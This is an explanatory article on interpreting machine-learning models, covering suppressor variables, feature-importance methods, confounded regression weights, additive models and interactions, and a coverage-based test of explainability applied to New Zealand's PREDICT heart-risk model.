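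This example also shows that editing the age field and actually growing older can affect the score differently. If someone adds ten years to the age field, the score falls by 5. If a healthy patient gets ten years older, her blood pressure rises by 5 and her score stays the same. It's hard to say whether such a model "uses" age, because it takes age as an input only to make its output independent of age.

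### Activation patterns

In 2013, Haufe and colleagues explained the problem by distinguishing backward models from forward models. A classifier is a backward model, which estimates the signal from the measurements, while a forward model describes how the signal produces the measurements. In a linear forward model, each channel equals the signal times that channel's coefficient, plus noise. The coefficients, called the *activation pattern*, give the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. In the example with identical noise, the pattern is (1, 0), while the weights are (1, −1).

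Their proposed repair computes the pattern from a trained linear model. The analyst multiplies the covariance matrix of the inputs by the weights, which gives the covariance of each input with the model's output. For x₂ in the version with normally distributed noise, the result is:

w₁ × cov(x₁, x₂) + w₂ × var(x₂) = a·c·s₁·s₂ − a·c·(s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0

The noise in x₁ makes the output rise and fall with x₂, and the negative weight on x₂ cancels this exactly. With the numbers above, the entries are about 0.91 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for x₁ counts only the noise and gives 0.20, but the zero for x₂ is the same.)

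An analyst needs both the weights and the pattern, because the weights specify how to combine the inputs to recover the signal, while the pattern shows which inputs the recovered signal appears in. Anyone who used the pattern as weights would discard x₂ and fall back to 87% accuracy. The pattern can also be non-zero for a feature that the model ignores. If the rent formula had a weight of zero on the number of rooms, that feature would still have a positive entry in the pattern, because large flats have more rooms and higher predicted rents.

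Haufe and colleagues describe two users with different needs. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which brain regions are involved in a function, and could remove the wrong tissue if they relied on classifier weights. A paralysed patient who communicates through a brain-computer interface mainly needs it to decode the signal accurately, which requires the weights that cancel noise.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest a more cautious remedy: interpret only a model's accuracy, not its weights. To find where the brain holds some information, researchers can train a separate decoder on each region and see which ones predict successfully. This avoids the suppressor problem between regions, but researchers no longer read the weights, and being able to read them was the reason for calling the model interpretable.

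### How importance scores treat a suppressor

Since a raw weight can mislead, an analyst might use one of the many methods for scoring each feature's importance. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain complex models, but they also work on linear ones, where analysts can derive the right answer on paper. Wilming and colleagues did this for the two-feature problem.

Some methods use Shapley values, an idea from game theory. They reveal the features of one case in every possible order, record how much the expected output changes when each feature becomes known, and average the changes. SHAP, a popular implementation, simplifies the calculation by treating known and unknown features as independent. Other versions use the known features to estimate the unknown ones.

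| Method | What it measures in a linear model | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the weight itself | not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | average output as one feature changes and the others keep their usual distribution | not zero |
| Pixel flipping | extra error after setting one weight to zero | not zero |
| Permutation importance | extra error after shuffling one feature | not zero |
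| SHAP, treating features as independent | weight times distance from the average | not zero |
| Shapley values that respect correlations | average change in the expected output | not zero |
| Integrated gradients | contribution relative to a chosen baseline | not zero |
| LIME | weights of a linear model fitted around one case | not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | not zero |
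| Activation pattern | covariance of the feature with the output | zero |
| M-plot | average output among cases that share a value of the feature | zero |
| FIRM | how much that average varies | zero |

A counterfactual explanation could lead to the mistake in practice. With weights of 0.70 and −0.71, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary alters both features by nearly the same amount. A patient would be told, correctly, that a different x₂ would have changed the diagnosis, and could wrongly conclude that it would also have changed the disease.

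Shapley values can also divide R², the share of the target's variation that a model explains, among the features. The feature x₂ gets zero when the values are computed from the full model alone, but a nonzero share under the original procedure, which trains a new model for every subset of features.

Wilming and colleagues say that some methods give x₂ zero importance because they take the correlations in the data into account. That can't be enough, because Shapley values that take correlations into account still give x₂ some importance. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't change the expected output. Once x₁ is known, though, learning x₂ does change it, because x₂ helps estimate how much of x₁ is noise. Shapley values average over both orders of learning the two features, so they include that change.

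These results are a problem only if "important" means "related to the target". Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish this meaning from influence on the model's decision, and argue for making it a minimum requirement for calling a feature important. The 2026 paper calls this requirement the *statistical association property*. A method has the property if a non-zero score always indicates that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. If "important" instead means influencing the model's decision, x₂ is important, since the classifier's accuracy falls from 97% to 87% without it. Permutation importance correctly measures this kind of loss, but a reader who takes the score as evidence that x₂ is related to the disease will be misled.

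Wilming, Budding and colleagues also tested the methods on data. They generated images from a known signal, a distractor and further noise, trained linear classifiers on them, and checked whether each method highlighted only the pixels that contained the signal. Most methods couldn't distinguish these pixels from suppressors. The researchers note that sparse models can have the same problem, because the best model may need its suppressors. Using five features instead of five hundred therefore leaves fewer weights to investigate, but those weights can still be misleading.

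### Weights that depend on the other features

The exact meaning of a weight assumes that the other features are held fixed, so the weight can change when features are added to or removed from the model. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Some invented numbers show how. Take 1,000 old people, of whom 800 are vaccinated, and 1,000 younger people, of whom 200 are. Unvaccinated people have a 20% risk of flu if they are old and 5% if they are younger. The vaccine lowers the risk by 3 percentage points in both groups. A linear model with both features fits these figures exactly:

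risk = 5 + 15 × old − 3 × vaccinated

Now drop old age from the model. Among the 1,000 vaccinated people, 136 old and 4 younger ones catch flu, which is 14%. Among the unvaccinated, 40 old and 40 younger ones do, which is 8%. The best model with one feature is therefore:

risk = 8 + 6 × vaccinated

Both models describe the data correctly. The −3 comes from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group, and the 6 comes from comparing all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people, who are mostly younger. A reader who sees only the second formula can't tell from it that a feature is missing, and might decide against a vaccine that works.

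Weights can also be unstable when the list of features stays the same. Suppose every flat in the agency's contracts has exactly one room per 20 square metres, and the agency adds the number of rooms to its model. Then "12 × area" gives the same rents as "240 × rooms", "6 × area + 120 × rooms" and even "20 × area − 160 × rooms", so all four formulas fit the data equally well. In real data the relationship is only approximate, so training does find a best combination, but it can depend on chance variations in the sample. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation. At 0.99 it is about 7 times as large. The sum of the contributions may still be stable, so predictions for ordinary flats barely change, but predictions for unusual flats can differ widely. For a 60-square-metre loft with a single room,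 the first formula contributes 720 euros, the second 240 and the fourth 1,040.

Penalising large weights makes the result look more stable, but partly by convention. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the lasso, which favours models with few features, may arbitrarily keep one of two equally informative features and set the other's weight to zero. The elastic net adds a second penalty that tends to share the weight between them. A weight of zero for rooms may therefore result from the training method rather than from how rooms relate to rents.

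### Weights as effects

Reading a weight as a causal effect requires more evidence than the trained model provides. Lipton warns that the associations in a model may come from an unobserved cause of both the feature and the target, though he says they can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment.

Even when researchers choose the features carefully to measure an effect, a model may have only one weight with a causal meaning. In the flu model with both features, if age is the only thing that influences both vaccination and flu, then −3 is the full effect of the vaccine. The 15 on old age is not the full effect of being old, because old people in this example are more likely to get vaccinated. Their average risk is 17.6%, against 4.4% for younger people, a difference of 13.2 points. This is 1.8 points less than the weight because old people gain some protection from their higher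 vaccination rate, which the weight leaves out by holding vaccination fixed.

Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading both weights as effects the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which medical papers usually print all their coefficients together. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the term in 2013, according to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*. A regression adjusts each feature's weight for all the other features in the model, but estimating different effects requires different adjustments. Adjusting for a common cause of the feature and the target removes a distortion. Adjusting for a mediator, a step through which the feature acts, removes part of the feature's effect. Adjusting for a collider, a common result of two other variables, can create an association between them that didn't exist before.

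The suppressor example also contains a collider, x₁, which both the signal and the noise influence. The signal and the noise are unrelated in general, but once x₁ is known, a higher noise reading implies a lower signal. The weight on x₂ reflects this dependence.

Several methodological guides warn that when a model is built to estimate one variable's effect, its other weights should not be read as effects too. *Reflection on modern methods* discusses a model built to estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk of blood clots, and advises that estimating another variable's effect generally requires another model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, considers the other coefficients not worth reporting. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that the weight on a common cause is misleading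 because, as in the flu model, a consequence of that cause is held fixed. The weights in most machine-learning models are even harder to interpret as effects, because developers usually choose features to improve prediction, not to measure the effect of a particular one.

A feature can, however, have an effect without having an association. Suppose that a lift adds 100 euros to a flat's rent and each kilometre from the centre takes off 40. If flats with lifts are otherwise like the rest but lie 2.5 kilometres further out, both groups have the same rents. A lift then has no association with rent and its activation pattern is zero, but a model that includes distance gives it a weight of 100, the amount in euros that installing a lift would add to the rent.

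By the usual definition, the lift is a suppressor. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* finds the same structure in a classic statistical puzzle. In its data, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, yet the treatment gets a non-zero weight once the regression includes the patients' sex. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues state that suppressors have no statistical or causal association with the target. This is true of their examples, in which x₂ only contaminates a measurement, but not of the lift. The proposed repair, which requires an association before calling a feature important, would reject the lift along with the heartbeat.

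### True to the model or true to the data

These examples are consistent with the exact reading. A person who knows that a model computes x₁ − x₂ can predict its output for any input. In Räz's terms, that person understands the model, and the examples show failures to use the model to understand the world.

A reader can understand the formula and still not know what relationships in the data produced it. The formula x₁ − x₂ is the best model if x₂ records only noise it shares with x₁. It could also be the best model if x₁ and x₂ were separate pieces of evidence pointing in opposite directions. The weights are identical in both cases, so the reader would need the correlations in the training data to distinguish them, and the printout doesn't include those.

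Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that an analyst must choose between the two kinds of question. They compare two ways of computing Shapley values for linear models. The *interventional* version breaks the link between known and unknown features, so each feature receives its weight times the difference between its value and the average. In the rent formula, an 80-square-metre flat in a city where the average is 60 receives 12 × 20 = 240 euros for its area. The *observational* version keeps the correlations and estimates the unknown features from the known ones.

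One of their test models is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has an average of 0 and all three equal 1 in the case to explain. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. The observational values are the same if the features are independent, but correlated features share their credit. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the definition gives observational values of 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

The observational version can assign importance to a feature that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational version assigned it importance because it's correlated with inputs such as waist size. That makes no sense as a description of the formula, but it may help someone check whether a model depends indirectly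 on a characteristic that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues add that simpler checks for correlation can also find such substitutes.

They then give a case for each version. In the loan case, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by importance under each version. Setting the top-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking came from the interventional version. This illustrates their point more than it tests it, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value already equals the change in the score from setting that feature to its average.

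In the other case, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a lasso model to predict it. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one did, because the lasso had kept some genes and dropped others that were correlated with them. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads the weight among correlated genes during training, gave a similar benefit without changing the importance method.

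The name "true to the data" overstates what the observational version does. It accounts for correlations, but it doesn't separate causes from their correlates, and Wilming and colleagues showed that it still gives a suppressor some importance. The gene experiment shows only that it can produce a better starting list for laboratory tests.

### Which uses need which reading

A developer who wants to know which inputs the software must collect can rely on the exact reading, as can a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the score. But an applicant can change the score without becoming better able to repay. Lipton notes, for example, that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Advice on how to repay a loan or treat a patient requires knowledge of causes that the weights don't contain.

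A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs to know which features are associated with it, and can use activation patterns or simply compare each feature with the target. A doctor checking whether a model makes medical sense needs more than these associations, because she may know that age has no bearing on the disease and wrongly reject a model that corrects for age.

A regulator cannot tell whether a model discriminates just from its weight on a protected characteristic. Suppose a hiring test gives women 5 points fewer than men of equal ability. A model that adds 5 points for women has a non-zero weight on sex, but this weight corrects the test's bias, which would return if the weight were deleted. If the test were fair, the same weight would be unjustified. In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that a regulator must therefore find out what role a protected characteristic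 plays in the data, not just whether the model gives it a weight.

Haufe and colleagues first called for formal definitions in 2024. They want researchers to start from what a particular user needs to know, state it as a mathematical problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They ask the same for linear models, additive models and decision trees, because supporters of these models rarely state which conclusions a reader may draw from them. They also acknowledge that no proof can show that a definition captures what the user meant. Some well-defined questions can't be answered from the available data. For example, recommending the smallest change that would improve a real outcome generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships, which observation alone can't supply.

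Their revised paper points to two newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which extend activation patterns beyond linear models and performed better on benchmarks with non-linear data. Both use statistical association as their standard, so they address the surgeon's question more directly than the landlord's question about installing a lift. Researchers have not settled on one reading. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values controversial, and computes both when it audits models trained on US census data.

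## How the parts combine into a prediction

A reader who knows what each input and weight means still has to combine them into a prediction. In the rent formula, this takes a few additions. Additive models keep the addition but replace each weight with a curve, so they show how much a reader can understand by studying one part at a time.

### Reading an additive model

An invented additive model for the letting agency starts from the average rent, 780 euros, and adds one number from each curve. The area curve is 0 at 60 square metres. The distance curve starts at +150 in the centre, falls to −30 at three kilometres and stays flat from there. The age curve starts at +50 for a new building, drops to −20 at 30 years and climbs to +40 at 100 years, because tenants like high ceilings. For the example flat, which has 60 square metres and is 5 kilometres out in a 30-year-old building, the model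 predicts a rent of 780 + 0 − 30 − 20 = 730 euros.

Moving this flat to the centre would add 180 euros to its predicted rent, and the same move would add as much for a villa or a new studio. According to Räz, people can read additive models because this lets them study each curve on its own plot. Unlike with a linear model, the reader can't generalise from one point on a curve to the rest. For example, moving the flat from 5 to 8 kilometres out doesn't change the predicted rent, which the reader couldn't have guessed from the first three kilometres.

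Binning the features of an additive model turns each feature's curve into a step function. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that such a model can be converted into a decision tree with at most one level per feature and one branch per bin at each split. With ten features of ten bins each, the tree can have ten billion leaves, too many for a person to read. The additive model computes the same function from a constant and 100 step heights, which a person could read.

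The additive form also makes a model easier to correct. The pneumonia case that Lipton retells came from additive models that Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) used on medical records, as Lengerich, Tan and colleagues note in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019). Asthma has its own term in such a model, so a doctor can see that the term's sign is wrong. A developer can then set the term to zero, or to a value the doctor considers safe, without changing any other term.

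This repair removes only the asthma term's contribution. If the records also list inhalers, training may have split the lower risk between the two features, in which case the inhaler term will still lower the predicted risk for the same patients. Deleting the asthma column and retraining can make things worse, because the model may then assign the whole effect to the inhaler term. Editing one curve therefore requires checking for related ones.

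### Similar accuracy, different curves

The asthma term was useful because it reflected a real pattern in the records. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan, Caruana and colleagues tested how far readers can rely on a model's terms to do that. They trained additive models with several algorithms on ten datasets. The most accurate models did about equally well but had noticeably different curves.

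One of the datasets covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. One model trained on it showed no effect of race on the risk of reoffending. Another, made of smooth curves called splines, showed a strong effect and was only slightly less accurate. A third model showed no effect of length of stay on risk, but in the spline model, risk rose steeply with length of stay. Someone who had seen only one of these models would have formed a confident and possibly wrong idea of the data.

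Part of the difference comes from how many features an algorithm uses. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small trees, cycling through the features in turn. Chang and colleagues also built a greedy variant that always picks the feature that reduces the error most. The greedy variant showed little or no effect for race and sex, possibly because it had already captured that information through correlated features. They say there is no easy way to tell which version is closer to the causal truth, but still recommend the one that uses more features because it at least alerts people to a possible bias.

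The greedy variant also did worse for some small groups. On census data, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, its loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to what happened) was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". On the Florida data, its loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants, but 2% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. These groups are too small to prove much, but a plausible explanation is that a feature that matters only to a rare group does little for average accuracy, so it is among the first to be dropped when an algorithm limits the number of features. This is a drawback of the sparsity that Rudin favours to help readers.

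Another of their examples comes from intensive care. The PF ratio measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and the EBM's curve for it shows a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. Staff seldom measure this ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. The spline model couldn't bend sharply enough to follow the drop, so its curve became distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk in that range. A doctor might well have found this smoother curve more believable, but it described the data less accurately. The EBM's curve is still dangerous for a patient whose measured ratio really is 332, because it assigns them the low risk of the healthier patients whose ratio wasn't measured.

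### When features act together

An additive model cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Suppose a lift adds 100 euros to the rent of a flat on an upper floor and nothing on the ground floor. Let x₁ be 1 if the building has a lift and x₂ be 1 if the flat is on an upper floor. The lift then adds 100·x₁·x₂ to the rent. If all four combinations are equally common, the best additive approximation is 50·x₁ + 50·x₂ − 25, which is wrong by 25 euros for every flat.

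Developers can fix the predictions by adding a term that depends on both features, but this makes the separate terms ambiguous. For features that are 0 or 1,

x₁·x₂ = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 0.25 + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

so the agency can write the same contribution in several ways:

| Formula | Separate effect of the lift | Joint term |
|---|---|---|
| 100·x₁·x₂ | 0 euros | +100 if both are present |
| 50·x₁ + 50·x₂ − 25 + 100·(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) | 50 euros | +25 if both or neither are present, otherwise −25 |
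| 100·x₁ + 100·x₂ − 100·(x₁ or x₂) | 100 euros | −100 if at least one is present |

All three formulas give identical rents. A reader of the first would say that lifts have no effect of their own, and a reader of the third would say that they add 100 euros. Lengerich and colleagues show the same problem with continuous features. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ appears to have two separate effects and an interaction, but it equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has no separate effects.

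To settle the matter, they propose the convention that an interaction should contain only what the separate effects can't explain. This leads to a decomposition known as the functional ANOVA. Their algorithm reaches it by subtracting averages from the joint table and adding them to the simpler terms. For the lift, the joint table has four entries: 0 and 0 without a lift, and 0 and 100 with one.

1. The average is 0 in the row without a lift and 50 in the row with one. The algorithm subtracts these averages from the table and adds them to the lift's own term. The second row now reads −50 and 50.
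2. The column averages are now −25 for the ground floor and 25 for upper floors. The algorithm moves these into the term for the floor, which leaves only entries of 25 and −25.
3. The lift's own term, 0 or 50, averages 25. That moves into the constant, so the term becomes −25 or 25.

Predictions don't change at any step, and the result matches the second formula in the table except for the constants. With uneven data, the algorithm has to weight the averages by how common each combination is and repeat the first two steps until nothing is left to move. Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to additive models trained on several real datasets and found large differences, including some contradictions, between the effects before and after.

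Under this convention, everyone who has the same model and the same data gets the same answer, but the answer changes with the data. If lifts are equally common on all floors and 10% of the agency's flats are on upper floors, the separate effect of a lift is 10 euros. If 90% are on upper floors, it is 90 euros. Lengerich and colleagues accept this and say that effects only make sense together with a data distribution. These averages are little use to a tenant on the ground floor. The full statement, that a lift is worth 100 euros upstairs and nothing downstairs, is the same in every version of the formula. It is short enough to give for one pair of features, but twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 triples.

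### MARS

Räz compares additive models with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which allow interactions but keep each piece simple. MARS uses hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen point and rise in a straight line on the other. Training adds the hinges, or products of hinges, that reduce the error most, then prunes the terms that contribute least. In the rent example, one term might be 5 × (area above 50 square metres) × (kilometres under 3). It adds 100 euros for a 60-square-metre flat one kilometre from the centre and nothing for a flat more than three kilometres out.

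According to Räz, people read additive models and MARS models in two stages. They first use the form of the function to see which features contribute alone and which in combination, and then examine the pieces, mostly by plotting them. If each term uses at most two features, every piece of a MARS model can still be plotted. The curves in an additive model can take almost any smooth shape, while a MARS piece is a straight line with a kink or a product of such lines. MARS also selects its features, whereas the usual procedure for additive models fits a curve to every feature.

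Räz sees MARS as partly combining his two paradigms, because it splits the range of inputs as a tree does and adds up contributions as a linear model does. The pruning step penalises both extra features and extra splits, and no theory determines how to balance the two penalties. A feature may be missing from the model because of how they were balanced. Grouping the terms in MARS doesn't remove the ambiguity of the lift example either. The product term above is never negative, so one could move its average into the separate curves for area and distance, which would make those curves look different.

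### A claim for every part and every combination

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), Merry, Riddle and Warren, computer scientists from the University of Auckland, base a test on the difference between parts and combinations. They want a standard for "inherent explainability" that a developer can show a model meets and a regulator can check.

They begin by drawing the model as a computational graph. Nodes stand for inputs, operations and outputs, and arrows show where each number goes. The rent formula becomes three inputs with arrows to one output. The inner nodes are questions in a tree and neurons in a neural network.

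Merry and colleagues then explain the graph in pieces. Each *annotation* has a part of the graph, a claim about what that part does, and evidence for the claim. For instance, a subgraph may compute b·(age − 50)² + c, where b > 0. The claim is that risk is lowest at age 50 and rises on both sides. The evidence is that the slope, 2b·(age − 50), is zero at 50 and increases with age. For parts too complicated for algebra, they accept experiments as evidence, such as removing the part and seeing what changes. The evidence concerns only the model, so a fully explained model can still be wrong about the world.

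Knowing that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure doesn't tell a reader whether the model adds the two, multiplies them or does something else. Merry and colleagues therefore ask for further annotations wherever parts meet, and define two kinds of coverage:

- *Structural coverage* is complete when every node belongs to a part with a verified explanation.
- *Compositional coverage* is complete when every required combination of parts has a verified explanation as well.

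A model is inherently explainable if there is an account that has both and runs from inputs to output. It is *explained* once somebody has produced that account. Merry and colleagues present the first condition as sufficient, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

### Large regressions, trees and dense networks

A regression with five variables passes easily. Each weight gets an annotation, and one more says that the five contributions add up.

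A developer can still annotate every weight in a model with 10,000 features, and could describe how the features combine by writing "all 10,000 features combine additively". Merry and colleagues concede that this description is well-formed under their definition, but call it vacuous because it would help no audience understand why the model makes its predictions. They would prefer the developer to sort the features into meaningful groups, such as laboratory values and medications, and explain each group before the whole. If no such groups exist, they say, compositional coverage fails.

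The large regression meets the formal definition, because the single sentence is true and anyone can verify it, and the definition requires nothing more. It fails only a separate, informal requirement that the audience understand the explanation and be able to use it. A regulator would have to judge whether an explanation meets that requirement, much as before.

Merry and colleagues' treatment of trees has the same weakness. They annotate each path from the first question to a prediction with a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this value". To explain how the paths combine, they add only that exactly one path fits any input, a statement they call simple and comprehensible. The same statement is true of a tree with a million paths, but there it is no more helpful than the sentence about 10,000 features.

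Merry and colleagues' example of a failure is a small neural network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections. Any subset of these connections could be a meaningful part, and there are 2³³⁶ subsets, about 10¹⁰¹. They conclude that nobody could find the meaningful ones, if there are any.

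The count alone can't support this. A linear model with 336 features also has 336 connections and therefore as many subsets, yet nobody needs to search them, because each connection is a sensible part by itself. Their better argument is that a dense network has no natural boundaries between parts. That makes the search hard but doesn't show that it must fail, and researchers who look for such parts use experiments on the network to guide them instead of trying every subset. Even if the search failed, the formal criterion wouldn't exclude the network. A developer could annotate each neuron with the weighted sum it computes and add that each layer passes its results to the next. Every part and combination would then have a true, verified description, but these descriptions wouldn't explain anything to anyone.

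The two kinds of coverage are still useful for showing that a list of weights is an incomplete explanation and for identifying what is missing.

### The PREDICT heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues carry out the whole procedure for PREDICT, a model used at about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. It estimates a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients, with separate equations for women and men. The model has 12 predictors and three interactions: age with diabetes, age with blood pressure, and blood-pressure medication with blood pressure.

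The model adds up the weighted predictors to a score η and converts it into a risk:

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

Here S is the probability that a reference patient stays free of the disease for five years, 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men. Each weight acts on the hazard (the rate at which events occur at a given moment), as a logistic model's weights act on the odds.

A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, with average deprivation and no other risk factors, has a score of 0 and a risk of 1.7%. Smoking alone multiplies her hazard by 1.86 and raises her risk to 3.1%. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, alone multiplies her hazard by 2.44 and raises her risk to 4.1%. The model has no interaction between the two, so their contributions to the score add up. But a woman with both has a risk of 7.4%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points, while smoking alone adds 1.4 points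 and atrial fibrillation alone adds 2.4. The features therefore combine additively in the score but not in the risk, which is the number a patient will look at.

The explanation has 12 annotations for single predictors, four for groups (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatment) and one for the whole model. Merry and colleagues report full coverage of both kinds. They had an AI tool, Perplexity, write a first version in about 15 minutes, refined it for about two hours, and then checked it against the original publications. Several annotations nevertheless contradict the evidence printed with them:

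- One says that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk. The hazard ratios below it are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, an increase of 8–9%.
- Another says that diabetes roughly doubles the hazard at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at age 70. The printed weights for women give 2.5 and 1.3.
- The annotation for the demographic group says that all its weights are statistically significant. Family history belongs to this group, and its own annotation says that the weight isn't significant for women.
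- The interaction between medication and blood pressure appears in two of the four groups. Adding up the groups, as the final annotation instructs, counts it twice. For a man on medication whose blood pressure is 30 mmHg above average, this interaction should lower the hazard by 15%, but counting it twice lowers it by 27%.

These mistakes are in the explanation, not in PREDICT. They show that full coverage ensures only that every part has a claim attached, so somebody still has to check the claims thoroughly. A reader with a calculator can find such mistakes quickly because each claim is next to its evidence. They would have been harder to find in a looser description of the model.

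The annotations also rely on conventions of the kind that Lengerich and colleagues describe. Merry and colleagues assign the interaction between age and diabetes entirely to diabetes, although it applies equally to age. The weight on blood pressure depends on how PREDICT's developers centred age. The printed weight means that an extra 10 mmHg raises a woman's hazard by 15%, which is correct at the average age of 56. If the developers hadn't subtracted the average age, the weight in the same model would mean an increase of 47%, the value at age zero.

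### The function, the code and the run

A complete explanation of PREDICT's formula doesn't cover the software that runs it at the doctor's practice. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency means knowing the algorithm as a whole, *structural* transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Räz places his own account of linear models and trees under functional transparency, and the annotations of PREDICT in effect belong there too, since they explain the published equation. Even when the equation is clear, a patient's result can be wrong because a programmer mistyped a weight or a missing cholesterol value was entered as zero. For small models, a person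 can often check the run by recalculating the result by hand, provided the software displays the inputs it used.

Some of the annotations go beyond all three kinds. PREDICT gives women on blood-pressure medication a 40% higher hazard, other things equal. The annotation explains that doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already at risk. This is very likely true, and it could keep a patient from stopping the tablets, but the weight is no evidence for it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls a model *interpretable* if people can understand its structure, and *explainable* if they can also connect that structure to what they know about the subject. Explainability therefore requires at least some interpretability. In these terms, the medication weight is interpretable to anyone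 who can read the formula, but explainable only to someone who knows how doctors prescribe the drugs.

### Larger models with readable steps

Some researchers try to give much larger models the advantages of simple ones by making the intermediate steps readable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for this. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The model's output may change only if a concept changes. And the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

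In the paper's comparison of methods, linear models and decision trees fail all three conditions, even though weighted sums are the paper's own example of a form that meets the third. They fail because all three conditions refer to concepts, and these models simply assume that their inputs are meaningful concepts. This objection is serious when the inputs are pixels, but weak for the letting agency's well-defined columns.

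Barbiero and colleagues also trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A model that could use only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual, a second component that could use anything else in the text, closed most of the gap.

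The results of Barbiero and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". When the residual was switched off, the perplexity of their best version returned to about that of the model with concepts alone, so the improvement came from the residual, which nobody can read. When the residual is on, the output can change while every concept stays the same, which their second condition forbids. Their design does keep the readable component separate. Training the residual can't alter it, and changing a concept has much the same effect on the output whether the residual is on or off. In the terms of Merry and colleagues, the readable component has a good explanation but the residual has none.

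Another approach is to leave out most of the connections. Gambhir and colleagues write that interpretability depends mainly on a model's form rather than its particular parameter values, except for special values such as zero. A weight of zero removes a connection, and with it a way for two parts to interact. Merry and colleagues expect sparse networks to be easier to explain for this reason. A neuron that connects to only 3 of the 16 neurons in the next layer suggests where one part ends and another begins. They report that their work on evolving sparse networks has produced models that perform well, but they give no results in the paper.

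OpenAI researchers applied the idea to language models in November 2025, using transformers (the usual type of network for text) in which most weights are zero. Barbiero and colleagues rate the range of functions that such models can represent as only partly complete, and that of ordinary transformers as complete, so they also see a loss of capability. They add that sparse weights constrain how a model computes but not what its components mean. A neuron with three incoming connections is easy to trace, but a reader who doesn't know what the inputs stand for still can't tell what the neuron means, just as a tenant can't make sense of a rent that depends on unnamed features A, B and C.

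## Why a tree or rule list made one prediction

A tenant who asks why the agency's tree predicted 820 euros for her flat can read the answer off the tree. The flat is larger than 50 square metres and the building is more than 20 years old. This answer is correct because every flat that meets both conditions gets the same prediction. Neither condition can be left out, because the prediction would change if either one failed.

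In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) ask whether reading a model is always enough to find out why it made a prediction. They call a model comprehensible if a person can find, without software, a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction and none of which can be dropped. They argue that trees and rule lists, which supposedly explain themselves, generally don't meet this standard.

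### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A *sufficient reason* for a prediction is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The complete input is always a sufficient reason, though not an informative one. A *minimal* sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. For the tenant's flat, floor area and age form a minimal sufficient reason, so the prediction would be the same at any distance from the centre.

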